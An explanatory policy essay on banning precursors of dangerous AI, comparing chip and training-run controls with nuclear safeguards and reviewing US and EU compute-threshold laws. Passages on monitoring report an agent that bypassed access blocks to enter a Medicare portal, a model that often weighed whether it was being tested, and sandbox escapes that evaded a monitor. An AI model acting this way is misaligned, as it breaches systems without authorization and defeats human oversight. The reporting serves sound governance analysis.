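# Banning the precursors of dangerous AI: chips, data centers and large training runs

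## Why a ban might apply before the dangerous act

An upstream prohibition bans a precursor, an activity that has to happen before a harmful act. Governments use such bans when the harm, once begun, would be too fast to stop or too hard to undo. In nuclear arms control, for example, inspectors watch the production of uranium and plutonium because a finished bomb leaves no time to react.

In AI policy, the precursors are physical and large. Proposals would prohibit, license or cap the accumulation of AI chips, the construction of data centers, or the training of models with more than a set amount of computation. American and European laws already attach duties, though not bans, to training above such a threshold. Supporters of the proposals fear that a sufficiently capable system could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control, and that the damage would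 be irreparable before anyone noticed. But nearly all uses of the same chips are harmless. How much time an earlier ban would gain, and how much harmless activity it would stop, has to be worked out for each stage.

### From chips to a running model

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, starts with hardware. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and specialized factories take several months to turn blank silicon wafers into finished chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Builders then install tens of thousands of chips in a data center with the power supply, cooling and fast internal network they need. A new data center commonly takes one to three years to build, but taking over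 an existing building can be much quicker.

The next step is training, in which the chips process vast amounts of text and other data to adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. Further rounds of training then shape how it answers and acts. The whole process takes weeks to several months and produces a file containing the weights. Anyone with that file and a suitable machine can run the model, which is called inference. The model loads in minutes and can then answer in seconds.

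Once training ends, a model can also run on far less hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the usual type of AI chip), while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. A training site of that size can cover several football fields and draw dozens of megawatts, whereas a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips fits in a cupboard and draws about ten kilowatts. Serving millions of customers still takes large data centers, but someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need that capacity.

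### The timing condition

Three durations decide whether a ban can work. Call the detection delay D: the time from the start of a violation until somebody notices it. Call the response time R: the time needed after that to decide and act so that the harm does not happen. And call T the shortest path from the violation to irreversible harm. The ban can prevent the harm only if

D + R < T.

T − D is the warning time, so the condition is that the response must fit within that time. T has to be the time for the shortest path because a violator in a hurry will take that path.

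To see how the timing of a ban matters, suppose a hypothetical case in which filling a data center with chips takes twelve months, training takes four, and irreversible harm follows one month after the model goes into use. Detecting a violation takes two months and responding takes another four, whichever step is banned.

| The ban forbids | Path to harm (T) | Warning time (T − D) | Time for a four-month response? | Harmless activity it also forbids |
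|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful use | 1 month | None; the harm comes first | No | Very little |
| The training run | 5 months | 3 months | No | Large training runs for harmless models |
| Filling the data center | 17 months | 15 months | Yes | Those, plus any other use of that many chips |

Moving a ban one stage earlier adds the full length of that stage to T, but it also catches more people who were doing nothing wrong. In this example, a ban on training applies well before any harm but still leaves governments a month less than they need to respond. It would succeed if they could respond in two months.

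The seventeen months also depend on where the violator starts. A company that has lawfully filled a data center to serve customers, and then uses it for a forbidden training run, is only five months from the harm. Arms-control specialists call such a rapid move from a permitted position a breakout, and the time it takes the breakout time. The measure became well known during the negotiations over Iran's uranium enrichment. An upstream ban therefore gives full warning only of violators who have not yet completed the stage it forbids. Better algorithms also shorten the warning, because they reduce the length of the training run and the number of chips it needs.

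Nobody knows T in real cases. Barnett concedes that the path to losing control of AI has no clear points of no return: researchers cannot say what a model will be able to do before they train it, or how much spread of hardware would be too much. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, which follows if a late ban is far worse than an early one. Someone who puts more weight on the lawful uses in the right-hand column can agree that T is unknown and still want better measurements first.

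### Why behavior is a late place to draw the line

A ban might apply to building a model because that is the stage outsiders could see, and it is over by the time a dangerous model misbehaves. The advantage of forbidding only dangerous conduct, by the user or by the model, is that people could build what they like and almost nothing harmless would be forbidden.

Stopping a finished model requires finding every place it could run. If it needs only a few chips, that means inspecting small clusters everywhere. Ordering the developer to delete it is not enough either. By Barnett's figure, the weights of the leading openly published models come to about one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit connection can copy in under 15 minutes. Ordinary training also spreads many copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even a state that had destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival, and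 Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. This also affects the timing condition, because if nobody can reliably recall a model once it exists, the last chance to prevent the harm may come when training ends rather than a month later. In the example above, a ban on training would then have four months to work instead of five.

The contrast between training and inference depends on current methods and may fade. Developers already get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, so a model that was lawful to train could become dangerous just by being run with more computation. At first, that would still take a lot of hardware, most of which would be in large monitored sites.

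Watching behavior also takes time, as an incident in Australia shows. The AI Incident Database dates it to 18 June 2026. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) was researching public spending on medicines when it reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the suspected breach in mid-August, during a review it began after a different incident, and notified Medicare on 10 September.

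The twelve weeks between June and September include about eight weeks before OpenAI detected the agent's activity and four more before it notified the Australian government. OpenAI spent those four weeks investigating because it wanted to give the government a full account, and it has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government could not respond during either period because it did not know about the activity. The delay did little harm because the agent did not reach individuals' medical records. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. If so, detection would now take less than eight weeks, but better monitoring would not have shortened the other four, because OpenAI chose to wait.

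Tests before release are supposed to catch bad behavior earlier. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that many of the properties that let one AI system monitor another are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, says that a model that recognizes a test and is capable of deceiving may look harmless during the test and act differently once in use. The 96% figure does not show that Mythos did so, but inspectors now learn less from a clean result than before.

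The same round of testing gives a rough idea of how often violations go undetected. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The conditions were artificial, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. Still, even a fast response can't stop a violation that nobody detects.

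### False alarms and over-inclusion

A ban can burden harmless people in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is a false alarm, in which inspectors wrongly conclude that somebody broke the rule. The other is over-inclusion, in which the rule itself forbids something harmless because it resembles or precedes something harmful, so harmless people are affected even when inspectors enforce the rule correctly.

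False alarms become a serious problem whenever violations are rare. Suppose that 1,000 sites have enough chips for a forbidden training run and that two of them are carrying one out. The inspectors have a test that flags 95% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent. On average it flags 1.9 of the two violators and 49.9 of the 998 innocent sites. Of roughly 52 alarms, then, fewer than two are real:

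1.9 / (1.9 + 49.9) ≈ 3.7%.

Catching more violators would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even a test that never missed a violator would leave that share under 4%, because innocent sites outnumber guilty ones by 499 to one. Flagging fewer innocent sites helps more. If the test wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, about 28% of alarms would be real. Keeping the original test and running a second one with the same error rates on the flagged sites would bring the share to about 42%, provided that the two tests do not err for the same reasons. That condition is hard to meet, since a site with an unusual but lawful workload may trigger both. A second test also takes time, which leaves less time to act on the warning.

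Suppose the rule instead banned any site from having that many chips, whatever it does with them. All 1,000 sites would be in breach. Counting chips is much easier than guessing at their use, so there would be almost no false alarms. But 998 operators who threatened nobody would have to shut down or shrink. Better instruments would have reduced the false alarms under the old rule, but they wouldn't help these operators. Only a narrower rule would, such as one that licenses approved uses. But licensing would again require finding out what the chips are really used for, and license holders could start a forbidden use sooner than they could under a full ban.

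Under the broad rule, which limits the amount of computing, nobody has to prove intent. Similarly, a driver over the legal alcohol limit has committed an offense even without driving badly, and the prosecutor needs only the blood test. Under a rule against training *dangerous* models, an operator with 50,000 chips can say that the run is for drug research or customer service, and the authorities must show otherwise, possibly before the model exists. Looking inside the model would not settle the matter either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for verifying them to other parties, whereas parties can measure and check quantities of computing hardware. The drawback of a rule based only on quantity is that it also bans harmless projects above the limit, just as drunk-driving laws penalize some people who could have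 driven safely.

A ban on precursors can limit over-inclusion by exempting some activities. The regime in Barnett's paper would forbid large training runs but permit inference on existing models, so businesses could keep using the AI they already have. Inspectors would then have to tell training from inference on the same chips, and the tools for that are still only prototypes and demonstrations. The exemption would therefore bring back some of the false alarms.

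### How the idea entered AI policy

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2024 report by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and sixteen others, makes the most influential case for governing AI through hardware. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had proposed a treaty with a global cap on computation in November 2023, but the 2024 report came from institutes at Cambridge together with OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and it gave policymakers a general argument. Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which can be copied without end, because someone must physically possess them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board later gave much the same reasoning, noting that frontier AI requires computing hardware, which can be detected, counted and withheld, and is controlled by a small number of actors.

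In *Artificial intelligence*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the report, Belfield said that governing AI models once they are in use could be "like chasing shadows" and that regulators should "look upstream to compute". The report suggested measures including an international registry of chips, limits on how many chips can connect to one another, and a start switch that several parties would have to press together before a risky training run. It described these suggestions as exploratory, recommended leaving out small-scale and non-AI computing, and warned that a registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

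Belfield modeled this on the control of nuclear supplies, which focuses on an input that has to go through "a lengthy, difficult and expensive process". Enriching uranium is slow, which is the property that matters for the timing condition.

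## Nuclear material as the forbidden stage: the 1946 plan, Iran and Iraq

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making enough of either takes a large industrial effort. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the explosion. Enrichment raises that share to 3% to 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for a weapon. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel. The later steps, shaping the metal and assembling the bomb, are easier to hide. Since 1946, governments have therefore tried to control the material as well as the weapon.

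### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants how the United Nations could keep atomic energy out of military use. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power company, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was its leading scientist. In March they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who oversaw the work.

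The consultants unanimously rejected an agreement that would have outlawed atomic bombs but let each country run its own mines, reactors and enrichment plants under inspection. They objected that most of the work needed to produce electricity is nearly identical to the work needed to produce bombs. An inspector in a national plant would see a lawful operation and have to judge what the owners meant to do with the product. Atomic Archive's online edition of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant using gaseous diffusion, an early enrichment method. These inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job, and they expected inspectors who did no research of their own to miss new methods. They also thought suspicion would grow, because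 a country that feared its neighbor was cheating would have a reason to start a secret program too.

So the 1946 plan moved the prohibition to earlier stages. It defined an activity as dangerous if the activity solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, or building the weapon. This covered uranium mining and refining, enrichment, the reactors and separation plants that produce plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run all of these, wherever they were.

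A country that opened its own mine or enrichment plant would then break the rule, whatever its purpose. The consultants wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". A passage in Atomic Archive's edition calls merely opening such a mine a "red light". Inspectors would still have to search for hidden mines, but they would no longer have to prove what a visible one was for.

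The plan limited over-inclusion by giving the dangerous work to the authority instead of stopping it. The authority's reactors would supply electricity to their host countries. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, under license, build power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues expected the authority's plants to produce about half of all nuclear power, with the other half open to national and private operators.

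The consultants also expected early warning if a country that wanted bombs seized the authority's plants on its territory, because everyone would know at once. According to Atomic Archive's text, the country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. In the timing condition, D would be close to zero and T at least a year. The authority would have only token guards, so other governments would have to respond. The consultants wanted the plants spread around the world so that those governments would have similar ones within their own borders and, if the ban failed, would start the arms race from an even position.

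Denatured fuel was the weakest technical part of the plan. The report estimated that a country that diverted fuel from a licensed power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. In April 1946 twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, gave a more cautious account in a press release, the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that building a plant to remove the added isotope and process enough material would probably take one to three years, but a country that already had such a plant would need only some months. Denaturing therefore gave a year's warning only if inspectors could be reasonably sure that no secret separation plant existed.

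Even that was too optimistic about plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb containing reactor-grade plutonium, which has more of the unwanted isotopes than weapon-grade plutonium. The yield was under 20 kilotons, according to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. By contrast, diluting uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 does make it useless for a bomb until somebody enriches it again. The modern distinction between low- and high-enriched uranium is based on this.

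The plan failed politically within a year. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman, to present it at the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would begin destroying its own bombs only after the system was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the original report but rejected Baruch's version immediately. Milder terms would probably have failed too. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb, and his negotiator Andrei Gromyko later felt certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the report containing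 Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

The monopoly over mines would have been unworkable by the 1950s anyway because, as Summerscales notes, uranium ore had turned out to be more abundant than the planners believed.

### How much material, and how soon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but does not own it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium and run reactors as long as they let the agency check that no material goes missing. The consultants of 1946 had rejected a similar arrangement. The Soviet Union proposed a very similar one in 1947, as a former French adviser recalls in the IAEA Bulletin (1986).

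The agency has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly its inspectors should notice. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Estimates of conversion time assume that the country has already built its workshops, practiced with substitute materials and completed every non-nuclear part, so they are close to the minimum. Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists the standard goals, which the agency may relax for countries where it has found no sign of secret activity.

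| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium (20% or more), as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

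The first row fails the timing condition. A country that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished bomb parts about three weeks before the goal's deadline for detection. Faster inspection would not solve this because, as Cochran points out, ten days is too short even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. Keeping a country at low enrichment would leave between three months and a year to respond, if inspectors noticed a diversion at once.

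The quantities are also disputed. Cochran argues that the agency's figures for plutonium and high-enriched uranium are about eight times too high, because skilled designers need far less. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the agency has not followed partly because halving the amount would require inspections about twice as often, and member states already give the agency too little money.

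### The one-year breakout time

Iran was enriching uranium under inspection, and by 2013 it could have made enough for a bomb very quickly. In 2015 it concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The agreement shrank Iran's enrichment industry but did not eliminate it. American negotiators had instructions to lengthen breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb, to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

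Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Each machine separates only a little, so engineers connect many into cascades. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supported the agreement, lists the main limits in its explainer *Appendix D*. Iran could install up to 6,104 of its first-generation IR-1 centrifuges and enrich with 5,060 of them for ten years. For fifteen years it could keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas and could not enrich above 3.67%. Before the agreement, its stocks included 7,154 kg at 3.67% and 196 kg at nearly 20%, according to the Washington Institute.

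Those limits work together because breakout time is roughly

work still needed / (number of centrifuges × work each does per year).

Engineers measure the work in separative work units, or SWU. Making 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Using the permitted stockpile saves nearly 1,000 of these and leaves about 4,400. An IR-1 does around 0.9 SWU a year, so under the agreement

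4,400 / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.97 years.

The American government's calculation was more detailed, but this simple version shows where the year came from. Before the agreement Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1s, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* records, and had enough low-enriched uranium to feed the whole dash. Starting from that material takes only about 1,900 SWU:

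1,900 / (10,000 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21 years, or two and a half months.

That fits the usual estimate of two to three months. The stockpile has such a large effect because the first few percent of enrichment take most of the work. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths, and enriching it to 60% takes about 98%. A stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already had most of the enrichment work a bomb requires, even though nobody could make a bomb from it directly.

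Breakout time is also an incomplete measure of T. It ends when a country has enough uranium gas for one bomb, and the Arms Control Association estimates that building and mounting the weapon would take several more months or longer. The association adds that Iran would be very unlikely to break out for a single untested bomb, and several bombs would need more material. On the other hand, American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants than to break out openly at inspected ones. The one-year figure did not cover secret plants, which the agreement addressed by giving inspectors access to undeclared sites.

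### Why the agreement limited centrifuge research

In the formula, breakout time is inversely proportional to centrifuge efficiency. A machine that does five times the work therefore cuts breakout time to a fifth if the number of machines stays the same, or lets a country keep the same breakout time with a fifth of the machines. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that a breakout in four weeks would take about 13 times the permitted capacity. Iran would need an enormous plant of some 66,000 IR-1s to reach that capacity, but only about 12,000 machines that each did 5 SWU a year.

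The assumed performance of each centrifuge matters too. The Washington Institute cites an American rule of thumb that 5,000 centrifuges of the P-1 type, the Pakistani design behind the IR-1, could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about six months. This is half the official estimate for nearly the same number of machines, and it implies that each machine does about 2 SWU a year instead of 0.9. Part of the agreement's one-year margin came from the poor performance of Iran's centrifuges.

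Better machines also shrink the plant that inspectors have to find. Cochran quotes figures from the nuclear engineer Marvin Miller for a plant that makes 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year with centrifuges of 5 SWU each. Such a plant would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square meters, slightly more than a basketball court. Very little gas would escape, because the machines run under vacuum and leaks mostly draw air in. The consultants of 1946 foresaw this possibility. They described the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as huge and heavy users of power, and warned that this was probably permanent but "not a law of nature".

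The agreement therefore restricted research as well as production. For ten years Iran could not accumulate enriched uranium from advanced centrifuges and could test only limited numbers and types of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). The United States said in April 2015 that research in the first decade had to be consistent with a breakout time of at least a year, according to Common Dreams (2015).

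Analysts disagreed about what would happen after that. The Arms Control Association expected that limits on advanced machines would keep Iran's total capacity constant in years 11 to 13. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which had seen Iran's unpublished enrichment plan, calculated that planned growth would cut breakout time to four months by year 13. The blog post *Coming Up Short* shows how a country could also add machines during the breakout. In its example, Iran installs six cascades of 6-SWU centrifuges every month. This cuts the time to make 1,000 kg of reactor-grade uranium from seven months to just over three, and the whole breakout takes four to five months.

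### How the year ran out

The limits did not last until year 13. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the caps on its stockpile and on enrichment, and it soon began enriching with advanced machines. By December 2020 its breakout time was three to four months, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran later enriched to 60%, and in January 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7%. According to independent estimates from that March, which FDD lists, Iran could produce enough uranium for seven weapons within three months. By July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. JINSA (2022), a think tank critical of the agreement, had warned that anything under two months could leave too little time to detect a breakout and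 respond.

Supporters of the agreement blame the American withdrawal. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research group that opposed the deal, blames the easing of American pressure after Joe Biden's election, as the title of its *Exploiting America's Declining Pressure* (2024) indicates. The dates partly support both views, since the first breaches followed the withdrawal and the largest came after the election. Iran announced many of its breaches itself, so poor detection was not the main problem. Governments had about six years between the first breach and the attacks of 2025, but they could not agree on a response that stopped the program while breakout time shrank to weeks.

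Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. The day before, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or told them what became of its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA last estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains more than ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates that estimate to the first day of the attacks.

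A second war began on 28 February 2026, again with strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that the draft would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. The two governments missed their August deadline for a final agreement. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that on 6 December Iran's official news agency quoted the country's foreign minister as saying that the path of diplomacy was not closed.

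In November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nobody outside Iran can now calculate a reliable breakout time, because that requires knowing the size of the stockpile and the number of working centrifuges, and inspectors can verify neither. The bombing greatly reduced Iran's known capacity, but it was followed by the loss of the inspections that would reveal any attempt to rebuild.

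### The aluminum tubes

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, and the inspectors missed it. The agency later gained wider powers of access, and American analysts were determined not to miss such a program again. In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a very strong aluminum alloy, and authorities intercepted a shipment in Jordan. Centrifuge rotors, the parts that spin, need strong material like this, and UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing the tubes.

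Most American intelligence agencies inferred that Iraq wanted the tubes for enrichment. In October 2002 their joint National Intelligence Estimate cited the tubes as evidence that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear weapons program. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for a practical centrifuge. The dimensions and alloy matched those of an artillery rocket that Iraq had been making for years. The Army's experts on conventional weapons should have caught the error, but they reinforced it by wrongly advising that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets.

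The tubes were for rockets. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of any other purpose. The American-led invasion began thirteen days later. The tubes were the main physical evidence for the nuclear claim, though the case for war also rested on claims about chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq on the American government's behalf after the invasion, found that the country had not restarted its nuclear program.

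Iraq's purchase of the tubes did break the import ban, but those who raised the alarm were wrong about what the tubes were for. Seizing the tubes didn't require knowing their purpose, but justifying a war over them did. Under a ban on a precursor, inspectors can avoid having to prove intent only if the penalty fits the precursor offense. If governments respond as though they had found the weapon itself, they need to establish the purpose, which takes time. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002 and took a little over three months to reach the correct conclusion about the tubes.

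### Where AI chips resemble uranium, and where they don't

Proposals for an AI treaty borrow from nuclear agreements, and part of the comparison holds. Inspectors can count chips much as they weigh enriched uranium, and a country with a lawful stock of either could build the banned weapon or AI system sooner if it later broke the agreement. Better algorithms, like better centrifuges, reduce the time a violator needs and the size of the site inspectors have to find.

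Uranium is in the ground in many countries, and the 1946 plan underestimated how much there was. Chips depend on a few factories, above all one company's, so new supply is easier to control at present than uranium mining ever was. But other countries can acquire the manufacturing skill behind this scarcity with enough money and time. Chips also wear out or become outdated within years, whereas uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, so a ban on new chips would reduce the existing stock if it lasted long enough.

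Civilian demand is a larger difficulty for AI. In 1946 uranium had few commercial uses, so an international monopoly would have displaced almost nobody. Power stations now use uranium, but they can run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, which inspectors can tell apart from bomb material by measurement. Chips have no comparable grade that separates lawful work from a forbidden training run. Limiting how fast chips can communicate might partly separate the two uses, much as denaturing was supposed to. The history of denatured plutonium is a reason to test whether a determined state could get around such a limit before relying on it for warning time.

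The comparison with nuclear material fails most clearly on copying. Each additional bomb takes about 25 kg more uranium-235, by the IAEA's measure, so a country that wants an arsenal has to keep its plants running after the first bomb. Other governments therefore have some chance to respond even after a successful breakout. Copying a dangerous model takes minutes and needs no further training run. Improvements in AI also spread more easily. To benefit from a better centrifuge, Iran had to manufacture and install thousands of them, which inspectors could count while they had access, whereas a better training algorithm can run on chips already in place.

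## Training-compute thresholds in American and European law

No American or European law bans training a large AI model, but several use the size of a training run to decide which developers must report to a government, publish safety plans or assess their models' risks. Lawmakers measure a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips carry out. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a duty applies. A ban on large training runs would need the same measurements, so these laws give some idea of how well it would work.

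| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
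| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about any "ongoing or planned" training of a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the weights from theft and what they found when they tried to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Such a model can be much smaller than a chatbot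 and still help someone design a pathogen.

Under another threshold, for hardware, anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power, regardless of its intended use. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about five weeks at a third of full speed, which is closer to what large training runs achieve. The government would therefore have received the hardware report at an earlier stage than a report on training. But the definition covered only machines in a single data center, so a company could have split the same number of chips between two sites and reported neither.

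President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office with *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The United States has had no federal compute threshold for reporting training runs since.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The duties are stricter for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety or society across the EU market. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

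The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the stricter group. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that wants to rebut this bears the burden of showing that its model does not match the most advanced models of the day. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter group. The criteria are in an annex to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, and include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

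A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate total compute before the main training run, because they have to plan and reserve the chips by then. An honest company's notice may therefore arrive before training starts or soon after. But the Act applies only to companies that put models on the European market, so a foreign company could train a model for use elsewhere without notifying the Commission.

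These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it cannot forbid training runs above a given size.

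### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well. The law covers a company as soon as it begins training a model on which it intends to use that much computation.

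Most of the duties come later, though. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the day the model is released. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from their internal use of the models. Developers don't have to tell California when they begin a large training run, so the state gets less warning than the Commission does. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of that size.

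*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policies. That purpose suits a reporting law better than a ban, because a ban would have to work the first time.

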